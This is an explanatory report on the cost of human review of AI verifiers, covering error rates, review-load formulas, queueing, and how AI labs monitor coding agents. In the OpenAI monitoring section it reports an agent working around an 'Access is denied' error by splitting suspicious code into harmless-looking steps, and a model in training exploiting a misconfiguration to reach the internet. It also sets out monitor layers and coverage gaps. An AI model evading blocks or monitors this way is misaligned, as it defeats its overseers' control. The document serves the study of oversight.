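# Human review as the cost bottleneck of AI verification: false positives, misses and when a verifier can act alone

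## What is an AI verifier, and why do people check its output?

An AI verifier is a model or program that judges whether another system's output or action is acceptable, correct or dangerous. Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that writes code and runs commands, to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, which are separate lines of work that colleagues may still need, and issues a command to delete them. A second model, acting as the verifier, flags the command before it runs, and someone has to decide whether to allow the deletion.

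The example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the verifier the company built for its coding agent, Claude Code. The second model has good reason to flag the command, because the request was vague and the deletion can't be undone. But the user may have meant all the branches or only the copies on their own machine, and checking the command more closely won't show which. In most of the missed dangers that Anthropic examined, its verifier correctly recognised that the action was risky but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

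People check a verifier's output partly because they have knowledge the verifier lacks, and partly because verifiers make plain mistakes, both flagging correct work and missing real errors. Checking takes hours from people who have little time to spare, and in many systems their time limits how much work gets through more than computing does.

### Four kinds of verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that takes a goal and the record of what an agent did, and returns a score. In the simplest case, the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For mathematics, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a function that takes a problem and a candidate solution, and returns either "reject" or "pass". Both definitions allow any method of reaching the judgement.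 The verifier might reason at length, run code, or poll the same model dozens of times and count votes.

Four kinds of verifier matter most for human review. The first, an action approver, reads an agent's command before it runs and allows or blocks it, as in the branch example. Anthropic's version receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

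A code reviewer reads a pull request, which is a set of edits that someone wants to merge into a program's shared code, and comments on probable bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's code reviewer, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

A flaw finder searches existing software for security holes and writes reports for its maintainers. No proposed change prompts the search, so the maintainers receive the report without warning and have to work out whether the hole is real.

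A proof filter reads candidate proofs and passes the probably valid ones to mathematicians. Nie and colleagues at Stanford built a filter called OSVerify, which has one component that searches for possible errors and another that checks whether each one is real and serious. OSVerify rejects a proof if it confirms even one serious error.

### Right and wrong flags

A flag is an item the verifier picks out as the thing it is meant to detect. Each item either is that thing or isn't, and the verifier either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows invented counts of each outcome for an action approver that reads 1,000 commands, 40 of them dangerous.

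| | Dangerous in truth | Harmless in truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 correct flags | 48 false positives | 80 |
| Not flagged | 8 misses | 912 correct passes | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call the misses false negatives. Five measures follow from the table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
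| Base rate | share of all items that are the thing looked for | 40 of 1,000 = 4% |
| Recall | share of dangerous commands that the verifier flags | 32 of 40 = 80% |
| Miss rate | share of dangerous commands that it lets go (one minus recall) | 8 of 40 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless commands that it flags | 48 of 960 = 5% |
| Precision | share of flags that are right | 32 of 80 = 40% |

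The same 48 mistaken flags give a false-positive rate of 5%, but they make up 60% of the flags that a person has to check.

The two are easy to confuse, even for specialists. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 agent runs that the human annotators of an earlier benchmark had labelled successful, judged 8 of them to be failures, and reported a false-positive rate of about 0.27. They divided 8 wrong labels by 30 positive labels, so by the definitions above the figure is one minus precision. Calculating the false-positive rate would require the number of failed runs in the whole set, including those the annotators had labelled as failures.

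Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is also misleading. The verifier in the table judges 944 of 1,000 commands correctly. A verifier that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would judge 960 correctly. Nie and colleagues make the same point about hard mathematics, where valid solutions are rare, so a filter that rejects everything scores well.

Many verifiers first produce a score, then flag the item if its score is above a threshold. A simple way to get a score, which Nie and colleagues use as a baseline, is to ask a model for the same judgement many times and take the fraction of votes for rejection. If an operator lowers the threshold, the verifier flags more of the items it should, but also more that it shouldn't.

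In practice, the columns headed "in truth" usually reflect a careful person's judgment, and careful people disagree. Rosset and colleagues had at least two annotators judge each of 106 agent runs. The annotators agreed with one another on whether the task had succeeded at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The verifier agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.58. When labels are this noisy, a verifier's measured error rate includes some of the annotators' errors.

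### Which class counts as positive

In this report, a flag is whatever the verifier picks out. An action approver's flag is a warning, but a proof filter flags the proofs it considers probably valid. The proof filter's false positive is a wrong proof that it passes on as probably valid, and its miss is a valid proof that it throws away. With this convention, the flagged items are always the ones that call for a person's attention, and a false positive always means that this attention was wasted.

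Authors have no common rule for which outcome to call positive, so a reader who applies one paper's definitions to another can get the result backwards. Anthropic treats "dangerous" as the positive class, so its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the verifier blocks. Nie and colleagues treat "valid" as positive. Rosset and colleagues treat "the task succeeded" as positive, so their false positives are failed tasks that the verifier marks as successful.

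Rosset and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.01 and a false-negative rate of 0.32 on their set of 140 runs. Their verifier almost never passes a failed run, but it rejects about a third of the successful ones. Under Anthropic's definitions, the same rates would describe a verifier that almost never raises a false alarm but misses about a third of the failures. A company that wanted to catch failed runs would be happy with the first verifier and alarmed by the second.

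### Who decides, and when

"Human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person's involvement, is too broad to be helpful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a narrower test, under which a person is in the loop only if the process cannot produce a decision without them. They compare a required approval to a gate, where nothing happens until the person acts, and a power of veto to a switch, where the process runs unless the person stops it. From here on, "human-in-the-loop review" means review in which a person's approval is required.

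Four arrangements cover most of what organisations do.

In the first, a person decides every case, though a verifier can advise them. Claude Code originally worked this way by default, requiring approval before each command or file change.

In the second, a person decides only the cases that the verifier flags. Passing a case to a person is called escalation. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes agents that take most routine decisions while people handle exceptions and high-risk situations. Escalated cases go ahead only if the person approves them, but nobody reviews the rest, so a dangerous command that the verifier misses will run.

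In the third, a person audits afterwards, perhaps by reading the logs once a week. Baum and Laux point out that such a review can change how the system behaves in future but not the decision it has already made. (If the results take effect only after the weekly review, the person is reviewing in advance.) Auditors learn most when they sample at random from all items, including unflagged ones. Without a random audit, an organisation may learn about a miss only when the damage appears.

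In the fourth, nobody checks individual decisions. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review of code. People still influence such a system because they write the instructions and can revise them.

A verifier acts alone when its verdict takes effect without a person confirming it first. A single product can allow this in some cases and not others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that the company's action approver will block or allow commands by default on several subscription plans, and that manual approval will return after repeated blocks. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

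An organisation can also believe it has a gate when it has none. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes effective gates from advisory reviews, which may record a rejection without stopping the software. Baum and Laux describe a human version of this failure, in which someone who must click "approve" on every decision does so without judgement. That person is necessary to the process but provides no oversight.

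### Why review is the scarce input

More computing power yields more model output, but not more hours from people who can tell whether the output is right. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the economic effects of this difference. In the model, each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, and a cost to verify, which doesn't fall as fast because checking takes human time. Firms can safely hand a task to machines if it is cheap to automate and people can afford to check the result. When checking is too expensive, competition still pushes firms to deploy the machines and leave their output unverified.

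The model plausibly explains why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can check any of them in seconds. It also predicts that firms that automate routine junior work will reduce the number of future reviewers, because people become experts by doing that work. The paper presents this as theory.

The best measurements come from software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests using AI, and they did so in ten months. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

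The company coped mostly by having humans review a smaller share of pull requests. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. This was one company, which was keen on AI and didn't cap what its developers could spend on it, so reviewers elsewhere may well face less pressure. Still, in a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said that they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects.

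Mathematicians report the same problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says verification "has become the expensive step" because people can now generate papers much faster than referees can read them.

More AI verification could be part of the remedy. Trębacz and colleagues argue that refuting a proposed code change usually takes far less computation than writing a correct one. In their tests, the reviewer caught a large share of known severe bugs using a small fraction of the computation that the code-writing model had used. But the test set held only bugs that people had already confirmed. When the reviewer raised something new, the researchers had to ask a person whether it was right. OpenAI's reviewer and its code-writing model are also the same underlying model with different tasks. Catalini and colleagues worry about this arrangement because two models with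 the same blind spots will agree with each other and both be wrong.

It is harder to say how much the human reviewers were contributing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later had to reverse fell slightly as human review decreased. The researchers take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because counts of reversed changes miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain.

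## How do small error rates become a large review queue?

If a verifier checks a million commands a day and wrongly flags four in every thousand harmless ones, it produces about 4,000 false positives a day, each of which takes someone a few minutes to review. The length of the queue depends on how many items the verifier checks, how common the dangerous ones are, its recall and its false-positive rate.

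### The review-load formula

Suppose a verifier checks N commands a day. The base rate is p, so Np of the commands are dangerous, and with recall r the verifier correctly flags Npr of them. The remaining N(1 − p) commands are harmless. With a false-positive rate of f, the verifier flags N(1 − p)f of those as well. Adding the correct and mistaken flags gives the number that people have to review:

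flags per day = N(pr + (1 − p)f)

Dividing this by the Npr correct flags gives the number of reviews it takes to find one dangerous command:

reviews per true find = 1 + (1 − p)f / (pr)

The 1 is the review of the dangerous command itself, and the rest is reviews of false positives. The result does not depend on N, so a busier system has a longer queue but needs the same number of reviews for each dangerous command found. The result also equals one divided by precision. In the earlier table of 1,000 commands, where precision was 40%, people had to review 2.5 flags for every dangerous command they found.

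Nie and colleagues use the same expression to measure how much expert time a proof filter requires, counting valid proofs as the true finds. They also give an upper limit of 1 + f / (p(1 − τ)) reviews per true find for an operator who doesn't know the exact recall but has capped the miss rate at τ. If one candidate proof in 100 is valid, the filter passes 10% of the wrong ones, and the miss rate is capped at 5%, mathematicians read at most about 11.5 proofs for each valid one they find.

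### A million commands a day

Suppose an action approver checks a million commands a day, and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Anthropic has published a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% for its own action approver. At those rates, the approver flags 83 of the 100 dangerous commands and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore face about 4,083 flags a day, of which about 2% are correct.

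The table compares this with a verifier that flags more items, with a recall of 93.4% and a false-positive rate of 8.5%. It assumes that each review takes five minutes and that a full-time reviewer spends all eight hours of the workday reviewing.

| | Recall 83%, false-positive rate 0.4% | Recall 93.4%, false-positive rate 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught | 83 | 93 |
| Dangerous commands missed | 17 | 7 |
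| False positives | about 4,000 | about 84,990 |
| Flags to review | about 4,083 | about 85,085 |
| Precision | 2% | 0.1% |
| Reviews per catch | 49 | 911 |
| Full-time reviewers | about 43 | about 886 |

The more suspicious verifier catches about ten more dangerous commands a day but requires more than 800 extra reviewers. Each additional catch takes about 7,800 additional reviews. An operator setting the threshold has to decide whether a catch is worth that many reviews, which depends on how much damage a missed command does.

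43 reviewers is a low estimate. If the agents run every day and people work five days a week, the company needs about 60 reviewers, before allowing for holidays. The estimate also assumes five minutes per flag, but a reviewer who has to ask a colleague whether anyone still needs a branch will take longer. At fifteen minutes per flag, the original estimate rises from 43 reviewers to about 128.

To reach 50% precision, the verifier would have to produce no more false positives than correct flags. With 83 correct flags a day, that allows 83 false positives among 999,900 harmless commands, or about 1 in 12,000. The example's rate of 1 in 250 would have to fall by a factor of 48, and two people could then handle the whole queue.

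Improving recall raises precision much less. If a verifier caught all 100 dangerous commands but still had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 2.4% of its flags would be correct, up from 2%.

### Why rare events make poor alarms

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the same argument to software that searches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. The paper's example is a site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day, and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

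A detector that caught both intrusions every day would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, if its recall fell to 70%, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. But if its false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms.

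The "base-rate fallacy" of the title means ignoring how rare something is when judging a test for it. Axelsson illustrates it with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

The next table applies different base rates to the action approver, keeping its recall at 83% and its false-positive rate at 0.4%.

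| Dangerous commands | Flags per day | Precision | Reviews per catch | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12,260 | 68% | 1.5 | 128 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,826 | 17% | 5.8 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,083 | 2% | 49 | 43 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,008 | 0.2% | 483 | 42 |

Once dangerous commands are rare, making them rarer hardly shortens the queue. Training an agent to issue them at a rate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 43 to 42. Of the flags those 42 reviewed, 499 in 500 would be false positives. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more log records without a proportional increase in intrusions.

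Axelsson found no experiments on how security officers respond to frequent false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. An officer might then ignore the alarms even when there were few enough to investigate.

In the published tests that Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than the limit for the imagined site. The worst results came from systems that flagged any unusual behaviour as suspicious. Some of the systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to the limit, but Axelsson suspected that the harmless traffic in the largest test was too similar to the traffic the developers had trained on. A test like that doesn't measure how often a detector flags harmless activity it hasn't seen before. The same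 doubt applies to an AI verifier whose false-positive rate was measured on last month's commands.

The rarity of dangerous commands greatly lowers precision, but it also makes an unflagged command very likely to be safe. In the million-command example, the verifier lets through about 995,900 commands, of which only 17 are dangerous, or roughly 1 in 58,600. This makes the miss rate hard to measure. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged commands would most likely find no misses, even if the verifier were missing twice as many.

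### What counts as one item

All these rates depend on what the verifier judges at one time. Axelsson counted ten log records as an event and acknowledged that a fuller study would use different units for different kinds of intrusion. For coding agents, the choice of unit is often between a single command and a whole session.

Suppose the million commands come from 10,000 sessions of 100 commands each, and the 100 dangerous commands all fall in different sessions. One session in 100 then contains a dangerous command. A verifier that judged whole sessions with the same recall and false-positive rate as before would flag about 123 sessions a day, and 68% of those flags would be correct. But the error rates would probably change, because a long session contains more harmless oddities than a single command. Each flag would also take much longer than five minutes to review.

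When a verifier judges each command separately, the chance of a false positive grows with the length of the session, which daily totals don't show. If the false-positive rate is 0.4% and errors are independent, a harmless session of 100 commands has a 33% chance of at least one false positive. In a session of 1,000 commands, one is almost certain. Agents that work for longer therefore interrupt people more often, even if the verifier is just as accurate on each command.

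### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

At five minutes a flag, 43 reviewers can get through 4,128 flags a day, just enough for the 4,083 in the example. If the company hires 40 reviewers instead, they get through 3,840, and the backlog grows by about 243 flags a day. After 100 days it is about 24,000 flags, and a new one waits more than six days for its turn. The backlog keeps growing for as long as flags arrive at that rate, because the reviewers never have spare time to catch up.

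Whether the backlog grows depends on whether the agents have to wait for review. If a person must approve a flagged command before it runs, the blocked agents stop issuing commands, so new flags arrive only as fast as reviewers can clear old ones. The company then has idle agents instead of a growing backlog. If people review flags after the commands have run, the agents keep working and the backlog grows until the company hires more reviewers or stops reading some of the flags.

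Delays become serious before reviewers reach full capacity because flags arrive at irregular intervals. A reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock can't use that time on flags that will arrive at eleven. Queueing theory has a standard formula for the simplest case, in which one reviewer handles flags that arrive at random and review times vary widely around an average of s (technically, they follow an exponential distribution). If the reviewer is busy for a share u of the day, the average wait before a review begins is s × u / (1 − u). For reviews that average five minutes, the formula gives these waits:

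| Share of the day the reviewer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

The wait rises steeply because the divisor, 1 − u, is the fraction of the reviewer's time that is free. Going from 95% busy to 99% busy adds only 4% to the work but removes four-fifths of the free time the reviewer has to clear the backlog after a burst.

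Waits are shorter when a large team shares one queue. The 43 reviewers in the example would be busy 99% of the time, but if flags arrived at random throughout their working day, the average wait would be only about ten minutes, because the team would finish a review about every seven seconds. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 0.405%, however, flags would exceed capacity and the backlog would grow. Few organisations can measure a false-positive rate that precisely, let alone hold it steady as their agents take on new kinds of work.

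### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a verifier, which it calls a monitor, to check the coding agents that its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) gives figures for the monitor's first five months. The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, reading the agent's reasoning and commands, and assigned a category and a severity level. It covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did during a task. No real conversation reached the highest severity. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the safeguards.

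A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. Even if each took an hour to investigate, one or two people could handle them. "Tens of millions" of trajectories means at least 20 million. From that many, a verifier with a false-positive rate of 0.4% would have sent people about 80,000 false positives, or more than 500 a day.

The figures also set an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Even if all 1,000 alerts had been wrong, the rate at that severity would have been no more than about 1 in 20,000 trajectories. This is lower than the 1 in 12,000 that the action approver needed for 50% precision, although the two rates aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI's monitor judged longer records. A verifier can therefore check a very large amount of agent activity without producing more alerts than its reviewers can handle.

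Tarre doesn't say how many of the alerts reviewers confirmed. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because the misbehaviour staged for red-teaming adds correct alerts. As a hypothetical example, if 600 of the alerts came from red-teaming and were all correct, and 100 of the other 400 were correct, precision would be 70% overall but only 25% on ordinary work. Tarre also gives no count of alerts below moderate severity, so the total could be far larger than 1,000.

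A short queue can also mean that the monitor is missing misbehaviour. If 1 in 10,000 of 20 million trajectories had contained moderately serious misbehaviour, there would have been 2,000 cases, and 1,000 alerts could have caught at most half of them. The same number of alerts could come from well-behaved agents and a good monitor, or from worse agents and a monitor that misses a lot.

According to Tarre, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that they might never have noticed. But employees tend to report what is easy to see, so this is weak evidence that it catches subtler cases. The company's latest monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes. OpenAI said that the test was easier than real use in several respects, and that it couldn't yet confidently measure the miss rate on ordinary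 traffic. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but 0.1% of 20 million trajectories is 20,000, or twenty times the number of moderate alerts.

Some reviews helped beyond the case being reviewed. One examined an agent that had received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting suspicious code into smaller steps so that none looked alarming. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this and changed them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but didn't stop.

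By July OpenAI had given some of the reviewing to the agents' users. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work on its own for very long periods. The monitor follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. No central team has to work through these alerts, but every false positive stops someone's work. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often without weakening the safeguards. It doesn't report the number of pauses or the false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how much the tuning achieved.

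The post reports that OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. A test like this can measure recall, but measuring the false-positive rate requires a large sample of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

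OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a different way to save reviewers' time, which is to run more automated checks before human review. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every piece of text it generates and pass possible problems to more expensive AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that all this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

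Successive checks can greatly reduce false positives if they make different mistakes. If two verifiers each had 83% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate, their errors were independent, and people reviewed only the commands that both flagged, false positives in the million-command example would fall from about 4,000 a day to 16. The number of dangerous commands caught would also fall, from 83 to 69, because a miss by either verifier would let one through. In practice, the errors won't be fully independent, since a command that looks suspicious to one model often looks suspicious to another, so false positives would fall by less.

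The August arrangement also sets a deadline. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A slow review therefore pauses the work, whereas under the March arrangement it only delayed an investigation.

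OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers that come before the human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company designed the first layer to catch as many risks as possible and accepts some false alarms there. An AI reviewer then examines what the first layer flags and looks for misses in a random 5% of what that layer lets through.

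Human reviewers alone could not read the random sample. In the million-command example, 5% of the unflagged commands is nearly 50,000 a day. Reading them would take more than 500 people, who would find on average less than one of the day's 17 misses. An AI reviewer can read that many, but it may miss the same commands as the first layer. The sampling doesn't apply to the staff's own coding agents, because their traffic skips the first layer and goes straight to the AI reviewer.

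The only figure for the human work is response speed. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in September, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. This is only one incident, but a three-minute wait is what we would expect if responders spend much of their time with no alert to review.

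## How should false positives be traded against misses?

Whoever sets a verifier's threshold has to decide how many false positives one catch is worth. Trębacz and colleagues published the quantity that they want each comment from OpenAI's code reviewer to maximise:

P(correct) × value saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The first term is the benefit of fixing a real bug, multiplied by the probability that the comment has found one. The code's author spends effort on checking either way, because they have to read the comment before they know whether it is right. A false alarm can do further harm, for example if the author "fixes" code that already worked. Making no comment scores zero, so a missed bug loses the benefit of a fix but carries no further penalty.

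### When is a flag worth raising?

Let P be the probability that a comment is right, S the value saved, V the checking cost and F the false-alarm cost. The comment is worth making if

PS − V − (1 − P)F > 0

Rearranging gives P(S + F) > V + F, and therefore

P > (V + F) / (S + F)

The table uses invented prices of $20 for checking a comment and $30 for a false alarm.

| Value saved by a correct comment | Comment if P is above | False positives worth accepting per real bug |
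|---|---|---|
| $10 | never | none |
| $100 | 38% | 1.6 |
| $1,000 | 5% | 20 |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

In the first row, even a comment that is certain to be right isn't worth the time it takes to read. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

In the last row, the verifier should flag nearly everything. If as few as 1 in 500 code changes contained a $50,000 bug, having a person check every change would pay off even without a verifier. At $100 an hour, a $20 check takes 12 minutes, so checking 1,000 false positives takes one person 200 hours, or five weeks. Flagging this much is worthwhile under the formula because it assumes a company can buy any amount of reviewers' time at a fixed price. Once the reviewers are fully booked, checking one flag means leaving another unchecked, and V is really the value of whatever the other check would have found.

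The cost of checking also varies a lot between flags. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said she had at first thought several comments on her own code were wrong, and that it took an hour of digging to discover the reviewer was right. At $100 an hour, a check like that would cost as much as a correct comment is worth in the $100 row.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

The formula seems to favour a reviewer that comments whenever a serious bug is possible. OpenAI nevertheless put precision before recall and accepted that its reviewer would miss some real bugs. Trębacz and colleagues say this is because people stop using a slow or noisy tool.

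Suppose one reviewer finds 80% of bugs but developers read only 50% of its comments, while another finds 60% and developers read 90%. If developers fix every bug they read about, the first reviewer gets 40% of the bugs fixed and the second gets 54%. A false positive therefore does more harm than wasting a few minutes, because it makes developers less likely to read the next comment. This also makes F hard to estimate.

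Moving the threshold trades false positives against misses, but giving the verifier more information can reduce both. Most earlier review tools showed the model only the changed lines, perhaps with some surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can search all of the project's code and run the code and its tests.

To compare versions of its AI code reviewer, OpenAI had experienced engineers grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects for correctness and importance (*Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025). With only the changed lines, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. With repository access and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results again. The grades are somewhat unreliable, since Trębacz said that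 even very experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain.

In deployment, OpenAI could also measure how often authors change their code after a comment. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. If 46% of the comments on Codex's pull requests were correct, then at the invented prices above, the average comment would pay for itself once a real bug cost more than about $79.

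But authors can ignore a correct comment or make a change they didn't need. The figure also doesn't show how many bugs were in the other 64% of Codex's pull requests.

Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the 46% and 53% that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code, though they acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests differ. But in their test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. Codex's bugs may be harder to find, or the reviewer may miss some of the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote them. In the same test, computation beyond a low level mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

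Users can change the balance themselves. Telling the reviewer to report only critical and certain bugs raises precision, while telling it to share every possible finding raises recall. On GitHub, the reviewer flags only issues at the two highest priority levels by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. A team that cares about typos in its documentation can write an instruction that raises their priority, in effect choosing its own value of S.

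Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also chose to limit flags. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes its system, which has up to seven specialised AI reviewers and a coordinator that discards speculative findings. The security reviewer is told not to flag, for example, theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found that developers quickly learn to ignore the warnings without limits like these. In one month the system carried out 131,246 reviews at an average cost of $1.19 and produced about 1.2 findings per review.

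Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a slower and more expensive system. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25, partly because the system checks each suspected bug before reporting it. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings incorrect, though they may not have marked every mistake. At the invented prices above, a false positive costs $50, so a $20 review would pay for itself by preventing one.

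### Why training needs a different balance

OpenAI tunes its automated checks for training the opposite way. During training, a grader scores the code a model writes, and training makes high-scoring code more likely. Trębacz and colleagues want these graders to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they accept more false alarms as a result.

The threshold formula helps explain this. Nobody reads each of the grader's flags, so V is only the cost of computation, and a false alarm may only spoil one training example. But if the grader misses a bug, the model is rewarded for writing it. If checking cost 1 cent, a false alarm cost 10 cents and a correct flag saved $1, the grader should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

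A grader can also have extra information about the task. A reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer wanted, so its objections can be wrong in more ways.

False alarms still do some harm in training, because a model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive grader may write overcautious or oddly stylised code. OpenAI therefore trains its reviewer separately from the grader, since a single verifier tuned for both jobs could do both badly.

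The best balance between false positives and misses for training is hard to find. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to help people find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. They could adjust this trade-off by changing how strongly they favoured longer critiques, but they didn't know which setting would ultimately produce the best model. Finding out would have required a separate round of human ratings for each setting, which was too expensive.

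Adding people improved the trade-off in that project. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the combined teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. But the contractors took about 50 minutes per critique, so this was an expensive way to remove false positives.

### Setting a limit on one kind of error

Instead of putting a price on each error, an operator can set a limit on one error rate and make the other as low as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In the version given in *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020), the operator chooses a maximum miss rate α and then solves

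minimise the false-positive rate, subject to miss rate ≤ α

For a verifier that scores commands by how dangerous they look, this means using the highest threshold that still catches at least 1 − α of the dangerous ones. Nie and colleagues similarly limit the share of valid proofs that their proof filter may discard.

Limiting misses does not limit the number of false positives. In the earlier example of a million commands a day, an operator who allowed at most 10% misses would have to choose the more suspicious verifier, which misses 6.6%, and find more than 800 extra reviewers.

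Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, show the same problem using data on whether defendants reoffended. They capped one error rate at 25%, and the other was well above that. They then let the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided. Both error rates among the decided cases were typically below 25%, but someone still had to assess the undecided cases further.

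A limit also implies a price for stopping one more dangerous command. In the million-command example, each additional catch took about 7,800 more reviews. At $5 a review, an operator who insists on the lower miss rate pays about $39,000 per additional catch.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove a related result for classifiers that can decline to answer. An operator can assign a fixed penalty to declining, cap the average loss on the answers given, or require the classifier to answer a minimum share of cases. In all three cases, the best strategy is to decline when the expected loss from answering is above some threshold, and only the way of setting that threshold differs.

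When dangerous commands become rarer, a verifier that compares each command's probability of being dangerous with (V + F) / (S + F) will flag fewer commands, because that probability falls. But a verifier with a fixed miss limit will keep the same threshold, so the queue hardly shrinks, as in the earlier table of base rates.

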